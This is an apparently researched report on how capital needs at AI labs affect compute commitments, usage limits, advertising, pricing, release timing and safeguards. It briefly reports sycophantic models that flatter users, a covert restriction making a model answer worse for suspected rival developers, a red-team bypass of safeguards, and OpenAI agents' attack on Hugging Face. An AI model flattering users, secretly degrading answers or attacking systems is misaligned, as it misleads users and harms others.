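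Amazon's $8.0 billion is about 7% of the $110 billion Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Forlini put Amazon's potential financing at $15 billion. Even if Anthropic received all of that and the $5.0 billion option on top of the $8.0 billion, Amazon would have funded about a quarter of the promised spending. Anthropic would have to get the rest from customers, other investors or lenders. AMD's deal is similar in proportion, with up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock against more than $20 billion of computing.

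As part of their chip deal, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI gains this right in stages, as it buys AMD's chips and AMD meets certain targets. OpenAI therefore profits if its own orders push up AMD's share price.

Outsiders can trace only part of the money. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with the filings of its suppliers, investors and landlords and found eighteen relationships. Both sides named each other in only four. Anthropic never named Akamai, to which it has committed about $11.6 billion. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

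### What a 90-day delay would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's bill of $70.7 billion for the year comes to about $194 million a day. At the end of September 2026 it had $146.6 billion of liquidity: $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and the rest in unused credit. The table compares the bill with that liquidity for the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted, its six-week training delay, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for every frontier lab.

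| Length of delay | Compute bills falling due | Share of $146.6bn liquidity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | $2.7bn | 2% |
| Six weeks | $8.1bn | 6% |
| 60 days | $11.6bn | 8% |
| 90 days | $17.4bn | 12% |

Anthropic also raised about $117.6 billion in November. Paying 90 days of bills would use about 7% of that money and its September liquidity combined. This estimate uses an average, and the real bills probably grow over the year as suppliers deliver more capacity.

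The calculation overstates the loss from waiting. Anthropic would owe the $17.4 billion even if it released its next model on time, and revenue from current models would still cover much of it during a delay. Anthropic could also keep using the machines to serve those models.

A pause in research would waste more money than a pause in releases. Roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and development in the first half of 2026. If that share of its machines sat idle for 90 days, Anthropic would waste about $11.6 billion. It would more likely use them for safety research or for customers it hadn't had enough chips to serve.

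But the calculation leaves out lost growth, which could cost much more. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. Suppose the next model would add $5 billion a quarter, and the company holds it back for 90 days. If customers wait, Anthropic loses $5 billion of sales once, less the cost of serving them. If they move to a rival and never return, it loses $5 billion every quarter, or $20 billion in the first year. Investors valued Anthropic at 22 times annualised revenue when it listed. At that multiple, permanently losing $20 billion a year would reduce the company's value by about $440 billion.

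One short delay is unlikely to cause a permanent loss, especially if rivals have to wait too. Still, the example suggests that losing customers is a bigger risk to Anthropic than the bills due during a delay. The contracts add to that risk because the later bills are much larger. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, Anthropic expects to owe about $381 billion, or $117 billion a year. The yearly amount is 1.7 times its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, although some of it depends on conditions that suppliers may not meet.

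OpenAI has less room for a delay than Anthropic. Its planned spending of $856 billion over five years averages $42 billion every 90 days, while it expected to earn about $36 billion in all of 2026. The early years will cost much less than the average, and partners will cover part of the bill. Even so, after a disappointing year, OpenAI would need to raise more money from investors sooner than Anthropic would.

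### Who loses if demand falls

If customers buy much less AI than the labs expect, the labs' shareholders lose money first, followed by the suppliers. Amazon could absorb a large loss, even though Anthropic alone accounts for about 19% of its cloud business's unfulfilled orders, but smaller suppliers could not. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Adding It Up* that the commitments held by Nscale were 3,133 times its annual revenue. The ratio was 2,057 for SB Energy, the SoftBank company developing the Ohio site, and 9.9 for Oracle.

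Investors already treat the suppliers' fortunes as tied to the labs'. On October 8, 2026, the day the *Financial Times* reported on OpenAI's annualised revenue, Oracle's shares fell 6%. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 8%, and those in AMD and Broadcom each fell 5%. Investors had overestimated the revenue figure mostly because they had included estimated sales through cloud partners, which OpenAI doesn't count.

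Lenders would bear some of the loss too. The Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, that AI companies were raising money in "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" ways, and that this makes stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Pension funds and insurers buy many such bonds, so people who have never invested in an AI lab could lose money.

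The Bank also estimated that these cloud companies have slightly more than $4 trillion of potential exposure. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt. The Bank was not predicting a loss of that size. It noted that recent market swings had caused only limited trouble elsewhere and that the UK financial system had been resilient.

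A fall in demand would also cancel some of the labs' commitments. Lenders would become more cautious, some suppliers would fail to finance their data centres, and Anthropic would owe nothing for capacity if the supplier couldn't meet the contract's conditions. In November, Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that suppliers who lose their financing may deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all. A week earlier, Musk had written that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money to companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue, though he had a reason to exaggerate because SpaceX competes with those companies. If he was even partly right, a downturn would leave Anthropic with smaller bills but less compute, and its suppliers with half-built sites.

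A lab in serious financial trouble could probably renegotiate even the contracts it has no right to cancel. Its suppliers might accept smaller or later payments to keep it from going bankrupt, particularly if they own its shares or have guaranteed its rent. But they would have little reason to help a lab that had plenty of cash and had chosen to slow down.

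## How capital needs have changed products, prices and usage limits

A frontier lab can't quickly shrink its computing bill, but it can change its prices and how it uses its chips within a day. If the need for money affects a lab's behaviour, its products and prices should be among the first things to change. OpenAI and Anthropic have made many such changes since 2025, though competition and the chip shortage could explain several of them equally well.

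### What an hour of chip time can earn

A lab can use an hour of chip time to train its next model, serve a paying company or serve a free user. Whichever it chooses, it gives up what the best alternative would have brought in.

A hypothetical lab has 1 million chip-hours a day and reserves half of them for training. Business customers want 300,000 chip-hours and pay $10 for each. That leaves 200,000 for 100 million free users, who each want to send ten messages a day. The lab earns a twentieth of a cent from advertising on each message. Its large model can answer 2,000 messages per chip-hour, and its small model can answer 10,000.

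Answering all billion messages with the large model would take 500,000 hours, more than the lab has. It can limit free users to four messages a day, or make the small model their default and answer all ten of their daily messages.

| Use of the chips | Chip-hours a day | Revenue a day | Revenue per chip-hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training the next model | 500,000 | None yet | None yet |
| Business customers | 300,000 | $3,000,000 | $10 |
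| Free users, large model, four messages each | 200,000 | $200,000 | $1 |
| Free users, small model, ten messages each | 100,000 | $500,000 | $5 |

The small model earns more from free users with half the chips, but gives those users worse answers. Sacra's *Why Sora failed*, a piece of investor research, estimates that a ten-second clip from OpenAI's video generator took about 40 minutes of chip time. If the lab also offers a free video tool that uses chips at that rate, 150,000 clips a day take 100,000 hours of chip time, as much as a billion messages to the small model. If business customers want another 100,000 hours, the lab can earn an extra $1 million a day by withdrawing the video tool and selling them those hours.

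Outside capital can allow a lab to offer more to free users, because the lab can rent more chips and serve them at a loss. OpenAI ran free ChatGPT this way for more than three years before it sold any advertising. When money or chips run short, a lab may cut back what it offers free users.

The lab could also train less, since research takes most of the compute at labs such as Anthropic. But if it cut research to serve more free users, it would risk having a weaker model to sell the following year.

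OpenAI's executives describe their business in similar terms. Its compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, or about $10 billion per gigawatt in both years. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, wrote that more compute would have led to "faster customer adoption and monetization", according to The American Bazaar. The figures are consistent with her claim, but they would look the same if OpenAI had bought more compute whenever revenue grew.

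### Limits on heavy users

In March 2025 OpenAI temporarily limited image generation in ChatGPT after a new image tool proved very popular. "Our GPUs are melting," Altman wrote, referring to the company's chips. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it gave free users a set number of messages with the full model and then switched them to a smaller "mini" version, combining the two options in the example.

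Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers on July 28, 2025, and introduced them a month later, in addition to existing limits that reset every five hours. The company said some people were running Claude Code, its programming tool, around the clock, and others were breaking its rules by sharing accounts or reselling access. One customer on a $200-a-month plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

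A flat monthly fee works only if light users pay for heavy ones. For example, a lab with 100 subscribers paying $200 each collects $20,000. If 95 of them use $100 of computing each and the other five use $3,000 each, serving them costs $24,500 and the lab loses $4,500. Capping the five at $1,000 each turns the loss into a $5,500 profit without affecting the other 95.

Resale undermines this because a reseller can run many people's work through one account. OpenAI's rules for its $200 plan also forbid reselling access or using the plan to power another company's service. In April 2026 Anthropic went further and stopped subscribers from using their allowance with outside agent software such as OpenClaw, which can work for hours without human input. Subscribers could still connect such tools to Claude if they paid for what they used.

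A shortage of chips explains the timing of Anthropic's weekly limits better than a lack of investors does, since the company raised $13 billion about five weeks after announcing them. Google's limits also suggest a chip shortage, because Google could pay for more chips out of its advertising profits. In November 2025 it cut free users of its newest image model to two pictures a day, in the same week that OpenAI cut free users of its video app, Sora, to six clips.

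### The closing of Sora

OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025 as a kind of social network for AI-made videos. It reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, and it gave each user 30 free videos a day. Sacra estimated that each clip cost OpenAI $1.30, so someone who used the whole allowance would have cost it $39 a day. Within weeks the head of Sora, Bill Peebles, called the economics "completely unsustainable" in a statement quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI shock as firm shuts down popular Sora AI video generation app*, and began selling extra clips to heavy users.

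On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app and website shut on April 26, and the company set September 24 as the last day for developers who had built Sora into their products, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. OpenAI told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs. Sam Altman later said that the company needed to "concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies, Business Today (2026) reported. In an interview quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, he compared the decision to OpenAI's choice, around the time of GPT-3, to drop robotics and other projects that were going well.

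Estimates of Sora's daily cost range from around $1 million (The Decoder, summarising the *Wall Street Journal*) to $15 million (Sacra). The lower figure seems more realistic for the app's last months, when it had only about half a million users, because $1 million would pay for about 770,000 clips a day at $1.30 each. Even at that lower figure, each user cost roughly $60 a month, three times the price of an ordinary ChatGPT subscription.

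OpenAI completed its $122 billion funding round the same month it decided to shut down Sora, so it was not desperate for cash. It also lost a planned investment by shutting Sora down. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for use in videos, but that deal ended before any money changed hands, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

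Sora was also failing. Its downloads had fallen 45% by January, and film studios and other copyright holders were complaining. Meanwhile, Anthropic was winning the business customers OpenAI wanted. *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end* (Çelebi, 2026) reports another reason Altman gave: making Sora profitable would have required addictive features that he didn't want to build. If so, OpenAI gave up Sora partly for its users' sake, though it is easier to refuse such features when an app is already losing users.

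Still, the need for revenue probably influenced where the chips went next. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) treated unprofitable, energy-intensive products as the obvious first things to cut before a stock market listing. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI also told employees that Altman would hand oversight of safety and security to other executives so he could focus on raising capital and securing data centres.

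### Cheap plans, expensive plans and advertising

ChatGPT had one paid plan for individuals, at $20 a month, until OpenAI added the $200 Pro plan in December 2024. A month later, Altman said OpenAI was losing money on Pro because people used it much more than expected. Anthropic introduced $100 and $200 plans in April 2025. In August 2025, OpenAI tried out a cheap plan in India, called Go, at 399 rupees a month (Willison, 2026).

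Many software companies sell cheap and expensive versions of a product because customers differ in what they can pay. AI labs also use these versions to ration scarce chips, giving customers who pay more a larger number of messages, better models or both.

On January 16, 2026, OpenAI brought its Go plan to the United States at $8 a month and said it would test ads there on Go and the free version. More expensive plans would have no ads. OpenAI said in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would let more people use its tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". It promised to keep ads separate from answers and label them, to keep conversations private from advertisers, and to let people turn off personalisation. It would not show ads to users it believed were under 18, or beside conversations about health or politics.

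In May 2024, Altman had called advertising in AI answers "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", according to Storyboard18. When he confirmed in January 2026 that OpenAI would test ads in ChatGPT, he mentioned the immense cost of running AI systems. OpenAI's operating loss had exceeded its revenue in 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) linked the move to a possible stock market listing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) quoted Friar defending the ads a few days later on grounds of access, saying that OpenAI's mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay".

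ChatGPT advertising launched in February and reached $1 billion of annualised revenue by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that by October OpenAI was selling ads in 83 countries to more than 100,000 advertisers, five times as many as in late August. Friar said in early December that the annualised figure had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on November 30. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautioned that a shopping peak may not last.

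These sums are small for OpenAI, since even $3 billion is only 6% of its annualised revenue. About 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay for it, according to *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), an account of Bloomberg's reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Spread over the 1.1 billion who don't pay, $2 billion of advertising comes to about $1.80 a person each year, or half a cent a day, as in the example above. A Go subscriber brings in $96 a year at the American price, so OpenAI earns far more by persuading a free user to pay than by showing that person ads.

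Advertising is probably the clearest case of OpenAI doing something for money that its chief executive would have preferred to avoid. This doesn't show that investors caused it. A company with a billion free users has to pay for them somehow, and Google and Meta chose advertising long before they built chatbots. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, although it needs outside capital much less than OpenAI does. Outside capital may have delayed ads in ChatGPT by paying for the free version until 2026. Competition also delayed them. On December 2, 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red" that put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other work, and PPC Land described the ads as months late.

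### Business customers first

The same code red pushed OpenAI towards business customers. Fortune (2025) reported that a week later its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the code red would force OpenAI to "focus" as rivals improved their models and competed for those customers. OpenAI had a slow first half of 2026. Deutscher reported that growth picked up after it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, helped by its coding tools and ChatGPT Work, an office product. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its business sales had doubled in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026), and by November they made up most of its revenue.

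On December 3, 2026, Brockman told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users as OpenAI's main measure of success. He told them to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and to usually plan six months ahead instead of two years. He explained that user numbers "require a second step to turn into revenue" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*).

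Discounting means counting money for less the later it arrives. With a yearly discount rate r, revenue R that arrives after t years counts as

R / (1 + r)^t

At a hypothetical discount rate of 30% a year, $100 million that arrives in six months is worth about $88 million today, and the same sum in two years is worth $59 million. The slower project would have to earn 48% more to be worth as much. A high rate therefore favours products that OpenAI can sell soon to customers who already have budgets, usually businesses.

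The memo is unusually direct evidence that a coming stock market listing can change priorities. Brockman wrote, "We're going to become a public company, which means we'll have increasing scrutiny." According to *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026), he also wrote that greater efficiency would let OpenAI "put compute to revenue-generating purposes". The memo said OpenAI would sometimes "build for people and companies who can pay for a new capability" before offering it to everyone. *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026), a business consultant's note, drew corporate buyers' attention to that line.

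OpenAI was under financial strain by then. It expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and its annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below target. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. The company had wanted to raise $30 billion in September at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, but was struggling to raise even $20 billion at a lower valuation.

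Competition is a good alternative explanation for the move to business customers. Anthropic had already shown that companies would pay heavily for coding tools, and any lab might have followed. OpenAI had also been moving that way for a year, at times when it had no trouble raising money. Competition explains the memo less well, because a lab can respond to a rival's success without ranking projects by discounted revenue, and Brockman gave the listing as a reason.

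Brockman also said that staff should resist financial pressures that "get in the way of the mission", and that OpenAI would keep its free version and continue long-term work such as using AI to develop drugs. The company plans to keep adding weekly users. The memo was only days old in early December, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of how its products have changed.

### Lower prices and longer contracts

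Anthropic lowered some of its prices even though it needed money and couldn't serve all its customers. Nolan reported that cheaper new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, and would have risen by about $6 billion without the reductions. The lower prices saved customers an amount equal to about a tenth of that growth, assuming they would have used Claude as much at the old prices.

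Nolan suggested that competitors' price cuts may have forced Anthropic to respond. New models can also be cheaper to run, which lets a lab charge less without losing money. But Anthropic's compute costs rose faster than its revenue that quarter, so efficiency can't be the whole explanation. Competition seems the most likely cause, and customers benefited from it.

Anthropic's discounts for customers who sign multi-year contracts are more closely tied to its own obligations. For example, Anthropic might offer 20% off to a company that expects to use $10 million of Claude a year at list price, if the company promises to spend at least $8 million a year for three years. If the forecast is right, the company saves $2 million a year. If it moves half its work to a rival after a year, it still owes $8 million a year for usage that would cost $5 million at list price. The deal costs the customer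 more than paying list price whenever its use falls more than a fifth below the forecast.

Anthropic has promised Amazon and Google minimum payments on similar terms, so these contracts pass part of its risk on to customers. They also make its revenue easier to predict, which should please shareholders and lenders. Cloud companies sold computing this way long before Claude was released, and large buyers understand the trade-off. However, the contracts make it harder for customers to leave if Claude falls behind or if they come to distrust Anthropic.

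### What the changes mean for users

The way a lab charges affects how much it wants people to use its models. Under a flat subscription, each extra message costs the lab money, so it profits most from subscribers who use little. With advertising or usage-based pricing, revenue grows with use. As OpenAI shows more ads and sells more to businesses that pay by use, it has more reason to encourage long conversations and long-running agents, at least when it has chips to spare.

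In January 2026, OpenAI promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and said, "We prioritize user trust and user experience over revenue." Eleven months later, Brockman told staff, "Our most important business metric will be top-line revenue." A company can measure itself by revenue and still refuse some ways of earning it, but an employee deciding whether to make ads more prominent would find it harder to know which statement to follow.

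People worry that ads will bias a chatbot's advice. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers. Each of the 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Participants struggled to notice the ads, and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they knew about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive.

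OpenAI places labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers. After reports in December 2025 that OpenAI's models might favour sponsors, Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, promised that "ads will not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". However, the system that chooses the ads uses several messages from the conversation to work out what a person wants, then runs an auction among advertisers (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*).

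In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its ad test had found "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads. That is reassuring about how people feel, but trust would be a poor way to detect biased answers, because Tang and colleagues' participants preferred the biased version as long as nobody told them about it. A better test would have outsiders regularly compare ChatGPT's recommendations on accounts with and without ads.

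Flattery may be a more serious problem than ads, since it can keep people coming back even in a product without ads. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People who got flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

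This gives every lab a commercial reason to leave some flattery in its models. The link to fundraising is weak, though, because the problem appeared in models from several kinds of company, including some with plenty of their own money. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew its most flattering update within days, even though keeping it might have gained users.

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI studied emotional dependence by asking 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks (Fang et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how much time to spend, so people who were already lonely may have used it more.

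OpenAI has responded by reminding people to take breaks during long sessions and by training its models to encourage relationships with other people. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At today's 1.2 billion users, that would be 1.8 million people. Many of them are probably among the heaviest users, so advertising earns more from them than from most people, while a flat subscription earns less.

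## Whether financing has changed when capable models are released and who can use them

Releasing a very capable model is harder to reverse than changing a price, because people may already have used the model to cause harm or train a copy. If the need for money makes labs careless, that carelessness could do the most damage in their decisions about what to release. Critics can point to suggestive timing, such as Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, nine days before it priced its shares.

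### Releases close to fundraising dates

The table sets ten of the main financing events of 2025 and 2026 beside a major release by the same lab.

| Financing event | Release nearby | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 3, 2025: Anthropic announces a round | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 24 | 7 days before |
| March 31, 2025: OpenAI announces a round | o3, April 16 | 16 days after |
| September 2, 2025: Anthropic announces a round | Claude Opus 4.1, August 5 | 28 days before |
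| February 12, 2026: Anthropic announces a round | Claude Opus 4.6, February 5 | 7 days before |
| March 31, 2026: OpenAI closes a round | GPT-5.4, March 5 | 26 days before |
| Late May 2026: Anthropic announces a round | Claude Fable 5, June 9 | about two weeks after |
| June 1, 2026: Anthropic files its draft prospectus | Claude Fable 5, June 9 | 8 days after |
| October 26, 2026: Anthropic publishes its prospectus | Claude Fable 5.2, November 9 | 14 days after |
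| November 6, 2026: investors pay OpenAI $11bn | GPT-6 Cyber, November 5 | 1 day before |
| November 18, 2026: Anthropic prices its shares | Claude Fable 5.2, November 9 | 9 days before |

Every event has a release within 30 days, but so would most dates picked at random. Suppose a lab releases a major model every 45 days on average and pays no attention to its fundraising. In the 60 days around any given date, it will release 60/45, or 1.33, models on average. If releases happen at random at that rate (what statisticians call a Poisson process), the chance of at least one is

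1 − e^(−60/45) = 1 − 0.264 = 0.736

or about 74%. The result depends on which releases count. Anthropic launched four versions of its strongest class of model between April 7 and November 9, 2026, an average gap of 72 days. At that rate the chance is 57%. At one release a month it is 86%.

If releases came at random, the chance that all ten events would have one nearby would be about 5% at an average of one release every 45 days and 23% at one a month. Even the 5% makes the table look more surprising than it is, because two of the releases appear twice, so the rows aren't independent, and because labs space their releases more evenly than chance would. A lab that released a model exactly every 45 days would have at least one in every 60-day window.

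Four of the ten rows have a model release in the nine days before the funding event. If labs released a model every 45 days on average, four or more rows would show this by chance about 9% of the time. If they released one a month, the chance would be about 25%. This is at most weak evidence that labs launch models just before they raise money.

Model releases could also influence financing. Investors are keener to buy just after an impressive launch, so a lab may schedule its fundraising around its models. Companies selling shares have to disclose important news to buyers, which makes it awkward to hold back a finished model until after the sale. A launch can come too late to affect a deal that closes around the same time. Deutscher reported that investors wired $11 billion to OpenAI the day after GPT-6 Cyber came out, but they must have agreed to invest well before then.

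### How often Google and Meta release models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic released new top models more often than Google and Meta, at least by a simple count. This is what we would expect if needing to raise capital leads labs to release models more often.

| Developer | Main source of money | New top models in 2025 | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Investors | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 73 days |
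| OpenAI | Investors | GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 73 days |
| xAI | Investors | Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 | 122 days |
| Google | Parent company | Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 122 days |
| Meta | Parent company | Llama 4 | 365 days |

Much of the difference comes from naming. Google released improved versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and June 2025 without changing its number, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave similar updates new numbers, such as Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1. If those two updates count, Google also released five models that year. Meta's long gap had more to do with Llama 4's poor reception, after which it reorganised its AI teams. xAI relied heavily on investors but released new models no faster than Google.

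The companies also differ in ways unrelated to funding. Google, for example, has to fit each model into products such as Search that billions of people already use, which may slow a launch. It also competes with OpenAI for the same users, so investor pressure on one company can affect the other. Five companies are too few to separate these effects reliably.

Testing time would be a better measure of haste, but labs rarely publish it. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before launching it in March 2023. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with new models. The change is consistent with growing financial pressure, but a lab with ample money of its own can hurry too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card, which describes a model's safety tests.

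Anthropic tested the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 for thousands of hours in the weeks before its launch, with help from the American and British governments. That much testing need not take long, since 50 people working 40-hour weeks could do 4,000 hours in two weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute had only what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window", but it still made progress towards a general way to bypass the safeguards.

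### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-documented case of a lab holding back models it could have sold. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that protect important software, whose partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. According to Research & Development World, Anthropic also committed up to $100 million of free usage to the programme.

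On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, and everyone else got Claude Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards. The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

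Safety explains much of the delay. Anthropic had said in April that it would offer such a model to everyone only once its safeguards were strong enough, and in the month before the launch it doubled the number of staff working on them by moving people from other teams. But it was also in a hurry, and wrote that it wanted to release Fable safely "as soon as we could", even if the safeguards blocked too much. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the public release came less than three months after the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. A lab with no commercial pressure might have spent longer refining the safeguards, but here the haste mostly made the product worse for legitimate users.

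The cost of running the model probably mattered too. Fable 5 costs $10 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) that a customer sends and $50 per million that it writes, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic was short of chips and would have struggled to serve Mythos Preview widely. Even in June, it planned to include Fable in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had more capacity. But Anthropic could have limited demand for Mythos Preview by setting a high price, so the chip shortage doesn't explain why it refused most buyers.

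A restricted release also makes a model harder to copy through distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a very large number of a stronger model's answers. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect such attempts on Fable. It also built in a second restriction, which it at first hid from users. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on the company's governance, describes how Fable would give worse answers to anyone who appeared to be using it to develop a rival frontier model. Researchers found this in the model's published documentation within hours. Anthropic apologised about a day later and made the restriction visible, but kept it. The restriction protects the lead that investors are paying for, though Anthropic may also see it as a safety measure.

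Holding a model back can also be good publicity. TPI Media Group reported scepticism about the delay to Mythos, since awe at Anthropic's technology helps its business and would make its shares more attractive. Fortune (2026) noted that Glasswing brought the company closer to some very large businesses. These benefits were real, but publicity alone is unlikely to explain the delay, because the US government later considered the models dangerous enough to restrict.

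The two versions let Anthropic sell most of the model's value while withholding its most dangerous abilities. If more than 95% of sessions never trigger a safeguard, withholding those abilities costs little revenue. Caution would be much harder for the company if the danger came from tasks most customers pay for, such as ordinary programming, because restricting them would cost far more.

### Looser safeguards before the listing

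Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, two months before the company went public. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the release came with lower costs for some users and new privacy protections for businesses. Anthropic said its safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity.

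The fall in interruptions doesn't show whether safety got worse, though critics could see the change as a company relaxing its rules to please customers before selling shares. Suppose the old classifiers blocked 100 requests, five of them dangerous, and the new ones block only 15 of those 100. People are interrupted 85% less often, and safety is unchanged if the 15 include all five dangerous requests. If they include only two, the other three now get through, and the company has given up some safety for sales. Knowing which happened requires the share of dangerous requests that get through, which the percentages don't include.

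OpenAI was becoming more cautious that week, while Anthropic was courting customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards on its new Astra model could mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate work. OpenAI needed outside money more than Anthropic did, so if financial pressure alone explained the difference, OpenAI would have been the less cautious of the two. Its caution more likely came from its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

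### Customers Anthropic was willing to lose

With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing business customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, even when customers used the model through another company's cloud. Anthropic said the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". Mowshowitz thought it contributed to slower growth in the third quarter, but Anthropic kept the rule after growth slowed.

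Anthropic warned investors that enforcing its rules more strictly could slow its growth. Customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That share of the third quarter's $17 billion would be between $850 million and $1.2 billion. A lab short of cash would find such customers harder to give up.

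In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the US military a version of Claude without limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It lost a $200 million contract, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Defense Department designated it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A judge blocked the order and the designation in late March, but a second, parallel designation remained in effect.

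None of this seems to have put off investors, since Anthropic raised money three months later at more than twice its February valuation. Some customers may have trusted the company more because it refused. The case is strong evidence that a lab with large reserves can turn away an important buyer, but little can be inferred from it about a lab that needs to raise money soon.

### OpenAI's cyber models and models kept for research

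OpenAI also offers its strongest hacking tools separately from its general models. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security specialists. GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. OpenAI's engineers used it to write 948 programs that exploit flaws in the Linux operating system and to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

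Safety is an obvious reason to keep a model like GPT-6 Cyber from the general public. Running costs are a weaker reason, because GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra, which OpenAI already serves widely. A separate product can also make money, since security companies may pay well for it. Most ordinary users don't need to write exploits, so OpenAI gives up few sales by restricting such tools, much as Anthropic restricts Mythos.

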